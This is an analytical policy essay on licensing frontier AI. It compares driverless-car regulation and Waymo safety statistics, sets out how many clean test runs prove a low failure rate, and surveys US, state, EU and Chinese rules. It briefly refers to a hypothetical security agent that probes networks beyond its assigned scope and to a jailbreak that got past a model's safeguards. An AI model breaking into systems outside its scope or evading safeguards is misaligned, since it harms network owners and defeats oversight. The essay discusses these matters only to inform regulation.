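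The DMV's suspension of Cruise shows that an authority can take a whole fleet off the road in a day if one company controls every copy of the driving software. The DMV had a permit system, mileage reports and crash reports, but it still relied for evidence on what Cruise's staff chose to mention in a meeting. An AI license should give the authority direct access to the raw logs after an incident.

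California's 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles make it easier for the DMV to penalize a company when a full suspension would be excessive. The DMV can now formally reduce the company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a safety driver. It can still suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information or there is an imminent hazard.

### Britain's responsible entity and the UN rules

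Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a standard most people can understand. That standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The difference may be large. Kalra and Paddock's figure for all US drivers comes to one death every 92 million miles, while Brookings reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates perhaps one every 200 million for unimpaired drivers.

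The act also sets out who is responsible for the driving. Each approved vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. If the car doesn't need anyone in that seat, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys. Withholding safety information from the authority can be a crime. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

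This division of duties would fit an AI agent well. The developer would answer for the agent's choices, and the customer would answer for the permissions it gives the agent. The "careful and competent" standard could work too, because British courts have long judged human drivers by it and other professions have similar standards. A careful and competent security tester would not break into a stranger's server just because the assigned one was too difficult. The standard is less helpful for abilities that no human has, or for an agent that works on ten thousand networks at once.

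On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which set common safety requirements and a shared validation method (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, using a safety case and a company-wide safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

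Automated driving has two sets of international rules because countries approve cars in two ways. UN Regulation 185 contains provisions for approving vehicles with automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and suits countries that check designs before sale. A parallel technical regulation can also serve countries where makers certify their own cars. It calls for tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, then monitoring after deployment (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An international standard for AI might also need two versions, because governments that refuse to license AI could still agree on what developers must test.

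The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology. The phrase "no unreasonable risk" leaves each authority to decide how much risk is reasonable and how much evidence is enough.

### The rule of three

The second of these questions has a partial answer in simple mathematics. Suppose an agent does something unauthorized with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how large *p* could be without making such a clean record surprising, set that chance at 5 percent:

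(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which was used earlier to calculate the 95 percent limit for tasks completed without a violation. A system whose true violation rate was exactly at that limit would still have a clean record one time in twenty.

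Kalra and Paddock, writing for the research organization RAND, applied the exact version of this formula to self-driving cars. The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

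An AI agent can be tested much faster. To show that it commits an unauthorized act in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, its developer needs about 30,000 runs without such an act. If each run takes ten minutes, a hundred copies working at the same time can finish them in 50 hours.

Demanding a perfect record is harsh on good systems, though. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 50,000, five times better than required, has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a failure. A longer test can allow a few failures and still be just as strict with bad systems:

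| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that an agent at 1 in 50,000 passes | Chance that an agent at 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% | 5% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% | 5% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 93% | 5% |

The authority has to choose the row before the test starts, and it needs a record of every attempt. If an applicant's agent fails on average once in 10,000 runs, an applicant who secretly repeated the 30,000-run test would have a better than even chance of getting a clean result within 14 attempts.

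An agent could also pass with an unacceptable rate of unauthorized acts. If customers give it 10 million tasks a day, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 it would commit a thousand unauthorized acts a day.

### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo now has almost the mileage that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. They had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data page. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and another driver then ran him over and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

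Waymo seems to have caused neither death, so it is debatable whether to count them. If both count as failures, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3, and the upper limit is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human benchmark. If neither counts, the limit is 1.1, about the same as the benchmark. But a fair comparison that left out Waymo's blameless crashes would also leave out those of human drivers, which would lower the benchmark. The comparison is rough in any case, because the benchmark is for deaths and the other figures are for crashes. Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough for a statistical finding on deaths. It would need about 600 million miles without a death to meet Koopman's figure for unimpaired drivers.

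The count has since become harder to interpret. In August 2026, a vehicle in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo, and the pedestrian died, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026).

The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and Waymo had about 3. Even the upper limit of the statistical uncertainty around such a small count is only about a seventh of the human rate. Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that it must by law send to NHTSA. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found fewer crashes after checking several companies' reports for 2021 to 2024 and discarding about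 a quarter of them, for example because no real crash had taken place. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that other drivers had caused most of them.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that a long wait for near-perfect autonomous cars would lead to more deaths, because people already die in ordinary ones. This is a reason not to demand too much proof of safety, and it also applies to AI systems that replace a dangerous human activity. It is much weaker for a system that adds a new danger, such as an agent that could break into thousands of networks in a night, because approving that system would not reduce any existing deaths.

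### Where clean runs stop helping

The rule of three is least useful for the disasters that a license is mainly supposed to prevent. Suppose agents built on one model do 10 million tasks a day, and the public would accept at most one catastrophe in a century. The catastrophe rate can then be at most 1 in 365 billion tasks. Showing this takes about 1.1 trillion test runs without a catastrophe, or three centuries of testing at the same pace. Testing always takes three times as long as the period the public wants to be safe for, unless the developer can run tests faster than customers use the product. Tests of a catastrophe also have to be simulations, and the model may notice that it is being tested. For such risks, the authority has to rely mostly on an argument from the system's design, as in a safety case.

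The rule also assumes that the future will resemble the test. Waymo's record comes from city streets that the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), in places with hardly any snow. The record also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. The fleet drove about 51 million miles between March and June 2026. At that rate, a new version would need around 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and Waymo will surely want to update it before then. The company relies on its safety case, not on this record, to decide whether each new version is ready.

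AI developers can at least repeat 30,000 simulated runs for every update. Their harder problem is people who study a system and deliberately change the conditions to make it fail, which human drivers seldom face. If an agent misbehaves on one request in a million, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly.

Finally, the runs have to be independent, and runs of the same model often aren't. *Waymo hits child near California elementary school in latest mishap* (The Independent, 2026) reports that by January 2026 officials in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 alleged violations by Waymo cars around school buses. Violations by 24 human drivers would be separate mistakes, but cars with the same software may have repeated a single mistake 24 times. Regulators already treat such cars as a single driver. After one Waymo hit a child near a school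 on January 23, 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry that covered an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

The same problem can make a test look far larger than it is. A developer might produce 30,000 runs by putting an agent through 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the agent tends to behave the same way whenever it meets a given scenario, the repeats add little. Statisticians estimate the number of independent runs that such a test is worth as:

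effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of repeats per scenario, and *r* is how closely the repeats agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If *r* is 0.5, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 600 independent runs, and a record with no failures shows a failure rate below 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. If *r* is 1, they are equivalent to 300, one for each scenario. An authority should therefore set a minimum number of different scenarios as well as a minimum number of runs.

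## How close current law comes to a license

No US law makes AI developers wait for an authority's approval the way drug companies and driverless-taxi firms must, yet in June 2026 the federal government took one company's newest models off the market and held back another's. A developer with a finished model needs to know what it must do before release, who can stop the release, and whether it may go ahead if the authority does not respond. The US drug law of 1938 allowed companies to go ahead in that case, but a 1962 law ended that rule.

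### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and decides whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The government may share its assessments with developers, but the public cannot see the tests or the threshold.

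The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so they can protect critical infrastructure. This review comes before the partners receive the model, so it could end well before the public launch.

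Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that ignores the framework therefore breaks no law. One that takes part can release its model after the 30 days, because the order never made the release unlawful. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the administration could not have created a licensing system by order without an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress.

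The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen would fall outside it. The imaginary security agent might well be covered, but the benchmark would measure its skill at breaking into networks, not whether it stays in its own, so reviewers might never learn of the two unexplained probes.

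### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026 but judged it too dangerous to release to the public, so it gave access only to the government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies. In June it publicly released Fable 5, which is essentially a Mythos model with added safeguards. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Anthropic had shown the government the new model before release and had worked with officials to reduce the risks.

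Within days, someone found a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the warning about it apparently came from Amazon, and that officials feared it would let unapproved users reach Fable's cyber abilities. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

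US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export rule could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were US citizens, so it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

Transformer concludes that the administration wanted to block Fable for all users and used export controls as a convenient tool. An official's remarks to Axios support that reading. The official said that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Those defenses have little to do with the nationality of Anthropic's customers.

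On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Anthropic had chosen to cooperate instead of suing. It also changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' nationality, presumably so that a similar order would not force it to cut off everyone again. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, did sue the government, so a court may still have to decide whether export law allows such a directive.

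### Why commentators called it licensing

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still suspended. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

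Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the delay of GPT-5.6 showed the government had not simply singled out Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though none did alone. OpenAI was under no legal order, but it had just watched the government remove a competitor's product in an evening, which made a request from the same officials hard to refuse.

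For a few weeks, two leading developers needed officials' agreement to sell their newest models to the public, as they would under a license. But a license also has set conditions, and neither company had a published standard to meet. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted. A developer planning its next model could not learn from either case what evidence would have been enough. Fable's release was also lawful until the directive arrived, so the government's action was more like a product recall than the refusal of a license.

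Because the government has not published its reasons for acting against Mythos, outsiders cannot tell whether it was making a safety decision or retaliating against Anthropic. It had been fighting the company in court over its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic tried to limit military uses of its models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. The center also describes a hypothetical administration that names one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. Nothing in the order would prevent this.

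Transformer calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release. Intervening that late disrupts customers who already depend on the model. It also will not always work with open-source models, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes.

Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a wider pattern of company-by-company interventions by an administration that opposes regulation. The government can make such interventions quickly, which matters when a jailbreak is spreading. The Center for American Progress would keep this speed by letting the president temporarily restrict a model if the government discloses the decision and the company can challenge it in court.

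### The framework and the White House accord

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August, an official confirmed without giving details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The government had still not published it on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

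One known gap is that the framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks what happens when the review period runs out. The order's text allows the developer to go ahead, but after June a cautious company would probably wait for a clear answer.

On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump. It relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains. The companies met officials on December 3 and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

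- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for these internal controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord.

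The first of these would be useful for the security agent, since its two probes are what such a process should find. But the accord gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop a release, so the company can launch the product even after a bad report.

### What the bills in Congress would add

Congress had passed none of the main AI safety bills by early December 2026. The bills differ most in how much the government would have to prove before it could stop a model.

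Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 outline called for licensing, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers above a compute threshold to take part in a new Department of Energy testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that refused could not release its system, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it released it anyway. However, the bill sets no score that a system must reach before release. The developer of the security agent would have to submit it for testing, but could then sell it even if the tests left the probes unexplained.

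Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act on July 23, 2026. It developed from a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post. The bill would require developers to report incidents and undergo audits. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

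The bill's license is for examiners rather than AI developers. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organizations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Under the text in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, these organizations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework and management are adequate. This would help with the shortage of trustworthy auditors. The government would still bear the burden of proof for stopping a model, and "imminent" is a demanding standard that two unexplained probes would not meet.

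The draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed in September would move some of that burden to the developer. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators also considered giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a release. Under such a law, the security agent's developer might have to explain the probes or show that its gateway made them harmless, but it could release the agent without doing either if the government didn't ask.

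The same draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Agreement is difficult partly because states with strong rules would lose them in exchange for federal powers that an administration might not use. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29.

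On the same day, Cruz blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner, who had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Warner had introduced the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he promised to keep trying. An earlier draft that Warner's office (2026) released in July would have set up an AI risk board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency. It defined a frontier model as one that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be modified" to do so. That wording would cover an open model that becomes dangerous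 only after fine-tuning.

Two other bills are at opposite ends of the range. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophes. That power is not a license because it applies only after the harm has begun. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit the most powerful systems, whatever safety evidence a developer offered, and would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency existed.

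#### After the midterm elections

The November 3 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan has been rewriting the Frontier Act, possibly without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Cruz told WFTV that he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

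Passing a law will still be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he would veto new rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member votes. As of December 4, AP found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain, and lawmakers had not decided whether it should override state laws.

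### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much milder than the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of those assessments. The developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

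No official has to read the report before the release, so a developer could in principle publish an honest account of alarming test results and launch the model at the same time. The law would still have some effect, because customers, journalists and insurers can read the report, and a company that breaks its own published framework can face a fine. Large developers must also send summaries to the state describing risks from their internal use of models, which most release rules don't cover.

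New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. It imposes broadly similar duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires large ones to register with a state office. The version legislators passed in 2025 came closer to a license because it would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition. Even the original version let the company make the first decision about whether a risk was unreasonable.

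Illinois also has a frontier safety law, sponsored by Representative Daniel Didech. Around the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Didech joined the sponsors of the California and New York laws in asking AI companies to agree to slow down until safety research catches up, with independent checks. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Wiener's office, calls the three laws the country's strongest on frontier safety. The sponsors' need to ask for a voluntary agreement suggests that these laws do not let a state hold back a model in advance.

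### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the broadest published power to stop a frontier model, but normally uses that power after release. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

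Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it. If it finds the developer in breach or has serious concerns about a systemic risk, it can require safeguards, restrict sales, or have the developer withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

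A developer does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to send the Commission a safety report by the time they release a model, but they can launch without waiting for a reply. If the model behind the security agent were above the threshold, the Commission could ask for the logs of the two probes and the developer would have to answer, but customers could already be using the agent by then. A 30-billion-parameter model like the one in the earlier example would normally fall below the threshold.

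The act requires a formal check before a system is sold for certain uses, such as hiring and medical devices. Most of these duties do not yet apply, and developers will be able to do many of the checks themselves. Where the law requires an outside body to certify the product, the check will be close to a license for that use.

### China's filing system

China comes closest to licensing public AI services. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. This is formally a registration, but in practice officials of the Cyberspace Administration review the filing and often test the model themselves. The provider cannot launch the service until they accept the filing, and a lack of reply does not count as acceptance.

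A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions about 31 kinds of risk and draws at least 1,000 of them for a test, in which at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Many of the risks concern the content of the model's answers, including statements against "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. The standard does little to test whether an agent would break into someone else's server.

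The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing. China's system shows that a government can make a large AI industry wait for approval before launching products, but it is much weaker evidence that a government can assess catastrophic risks this way.

### Would a US license give China the lead?

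Opponents of licensing argue that it would delay American companies and could help their Chinese competitors. RANE thought the restrictions of June 2026 threatened to slow US innovation and help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson has similarly warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". Trump wrote in September that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI.

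That last claim is hard to reconcile with China's filing system, which public AI services have had to go through since 2023. The opponents can fairly reply that China's rules mainly restrict models' output, while an American license would test their most valuable abilities. A Chinese company might finish its filing while an American one is still proving that its agent will stay within its scope.

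The time the American company would lose depends on whether it may keep developing models during a review. Suppose it finishes a new model every four months and each review takes two. If it can work on the next model during the review, each model reaches customers two months late, but the delay doesn't grow. If it has to stop development during each review, it finishes a model only every six months. After two years it will have built four models instead of six, and a competitor without such a rule will have gained two generations on it.

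So the argument is a good reason to be careful with development licenses. It is weaker against deployment licenses but still applies, because a company that sells its model two months later has less money for chips and learns later what its users want. If the lead over Chinese models is only a few months, customers abroad may also choose a Chinese product they can buy today.

Those customers also care about predictability. The Mondaq analysis warns that businesses outside the United States must now consider whether American AI tools could suddenly become unavailable. That risk came from a directive issued with 90 minutes' notice, under a system that officially has no licensing. A law with published tests, a deadline and a right of appeal would probably worry foreign customers less, even if it delayed each launch a little. Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told reporters that Congress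 could guard against the gravest threats without harming America's position in the race.

The lead depends on security and chip sales as well as release dates. If thieves copy an unreleased model, its developer loses its head start, so a license that required good security could protect the lead. Chips probably matter more. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If each was about as fast as an H100, they could perform the 10^25 operations of a large training run in roughly three hours at full speed. Selling them could easily do more to close the gap than a two-month review of each American model.

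Open models from China are a harder problem because anyone in the United States can download them, and they do not pass through the White House framework. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them. A US license could apply to American companies that host or sell such models, but not to someone who runs a copy at home. If a Chinese laboratory has already published a model as capable as the American one under review, the authority should be able to shorten the review or limit it to dangers that the published model does not create.

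Some critics worry that licensing would make the United States more like China. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that the Chinese government can veto AI products and control their output. If the White House had to approve every model, it could demand concessions from developers, at first for good purposes and later to restrict speech. This risk would be smaller if an independent authority made the decisions, its list of dangers excluded political opinions, and courts could overturn a refusal. The informal system of 2026 offers little of this protection, so keeping it would not avoid the risk.

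### The regimes compared

Of the regimes below, only China's makes the public release of a model wait for an authority's approval.

| Regime | What the developer must do before release | Who can stop the release | Does silence mean permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; it may offer up to 30 days' access | Nobody, under the order itself | Yes |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Nothing, unless a directive arrives | The Commerce Department, by forbidding access for foreigners | Yes |
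| White House accord | Nothing by law; the signatories promise audits and internal controls | Only the company | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Take part in government testing | The government, if the developer refuses to take part | Yes, once the developer has taken part |
| Frontier Act (bill) | Follow rules on audits and safety assessments | The commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
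| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Take reasonable precautions and prove it if asked | The government, possibly with a federal court; details undecided | Probably |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on the model by the time of release | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can seek fines | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register, if large, and publish similar documents | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can seek fines | Yes |
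| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks | The European Commission, usually after release | Yes |
| China's rules for public generative AI services | Complete a security assessment and a filing | The Cyberspace Administration, by not accepting the filing | No |

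## Granting, conditioning and withdrawing a license

If Congress made it unlawful to release certain AI systems without a license, it could assign the job of judging applications to a government agency, to private assessors whom the government licenses, or to a body that the industry funds and the government supervises.

### A government agency

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that from its first day could block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An agency can enforce its decisions, and it answers to Congress and the courts. Smith suggests housing it in the Commerce Department, which has experience with model testing and export controls, or the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and long practice in handling nuclear secrets.

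The Commerce Department already has a testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it is far too small to run a licensing scheme. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026). It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and office space, the whole budget would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computation.

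Money is the easier problem. Suppose an authority gets 30 applications a year, and each takes ten specialists two months and $500,000 of computing. The total is 50 person-years of work, at $20 million, plus $15 million for computing. That is about $1.2 million per application, less than two days of the imaginary security agent's supposed benefit to its customers. Applicants could pay this as a fee. Drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, whatever the agency decides. But Congress renews those fees every five years after the FDA negotiates with the industry, which gives the companies some influence over their regulator. An AI law could avoid this by making the fee permanent.

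Hiring examiners is hard because most of the people who can test a frontier model work for AI companies or universities. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that in April 2026 the administration appointed a director of the center and removed him within days because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after about three months. A rule against hiring anyone from the industry would exclude much of the available talent. A better rule would make examiners sell their shares in AI companies, keep them away from cases involving a former employer, and make them wait before taking a job with a company they have examined.

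The center's independence from the White House is also in doubt. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The Associated Press reported in November that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think closer ties could bring the center more attention and money, but they would be dangerous for a licensing authority, because a president's staff could approve a friendly company's model and hold up a critic's. Marcus points to another conflict of interest. The government has considered taking stakes in AI companies, and if it did, it would be licensing its own investments and their competitors.

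In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Enacting the bill would make the center harder to abolish, but a licensing authority needs more protection. Congress could set up a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms, though the terms would protect members only as far as the courts let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss them.

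### Private assessors

The Frontier Act would license independent assessors, who could start work sooner than a new agency because METR and Apollo Research already have some of the necessary skills. But a developer can currently limit what these organizations see or stop using them.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Medicine has had a similar failure. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a private German firm, certified its quality controls. PIP's staff knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence.

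An authority can remove most of an assessor's incentive to please the developer by choosing the assessor itself and paying it from a common fund. It should also make full access a condition of the license, including access to models the developer uses only internally, and allow unannounced visits. The assessor would then report its findings, and the authority would decide whether to grant the license.

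### An industry body under public supervision

In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices US stockbrokers. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Hassabis argues that most of the money for the AI body would have to come from the industry, because testing needs expensive computers and people whom companies also want to hire. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

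The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold. Any model that scored above it would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. The body would test these models for cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones without the companies' help. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown in development.

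The head of Microsoft endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Kahn also reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had generally opposed licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. The administration was considering a similar body that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have his proposed body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

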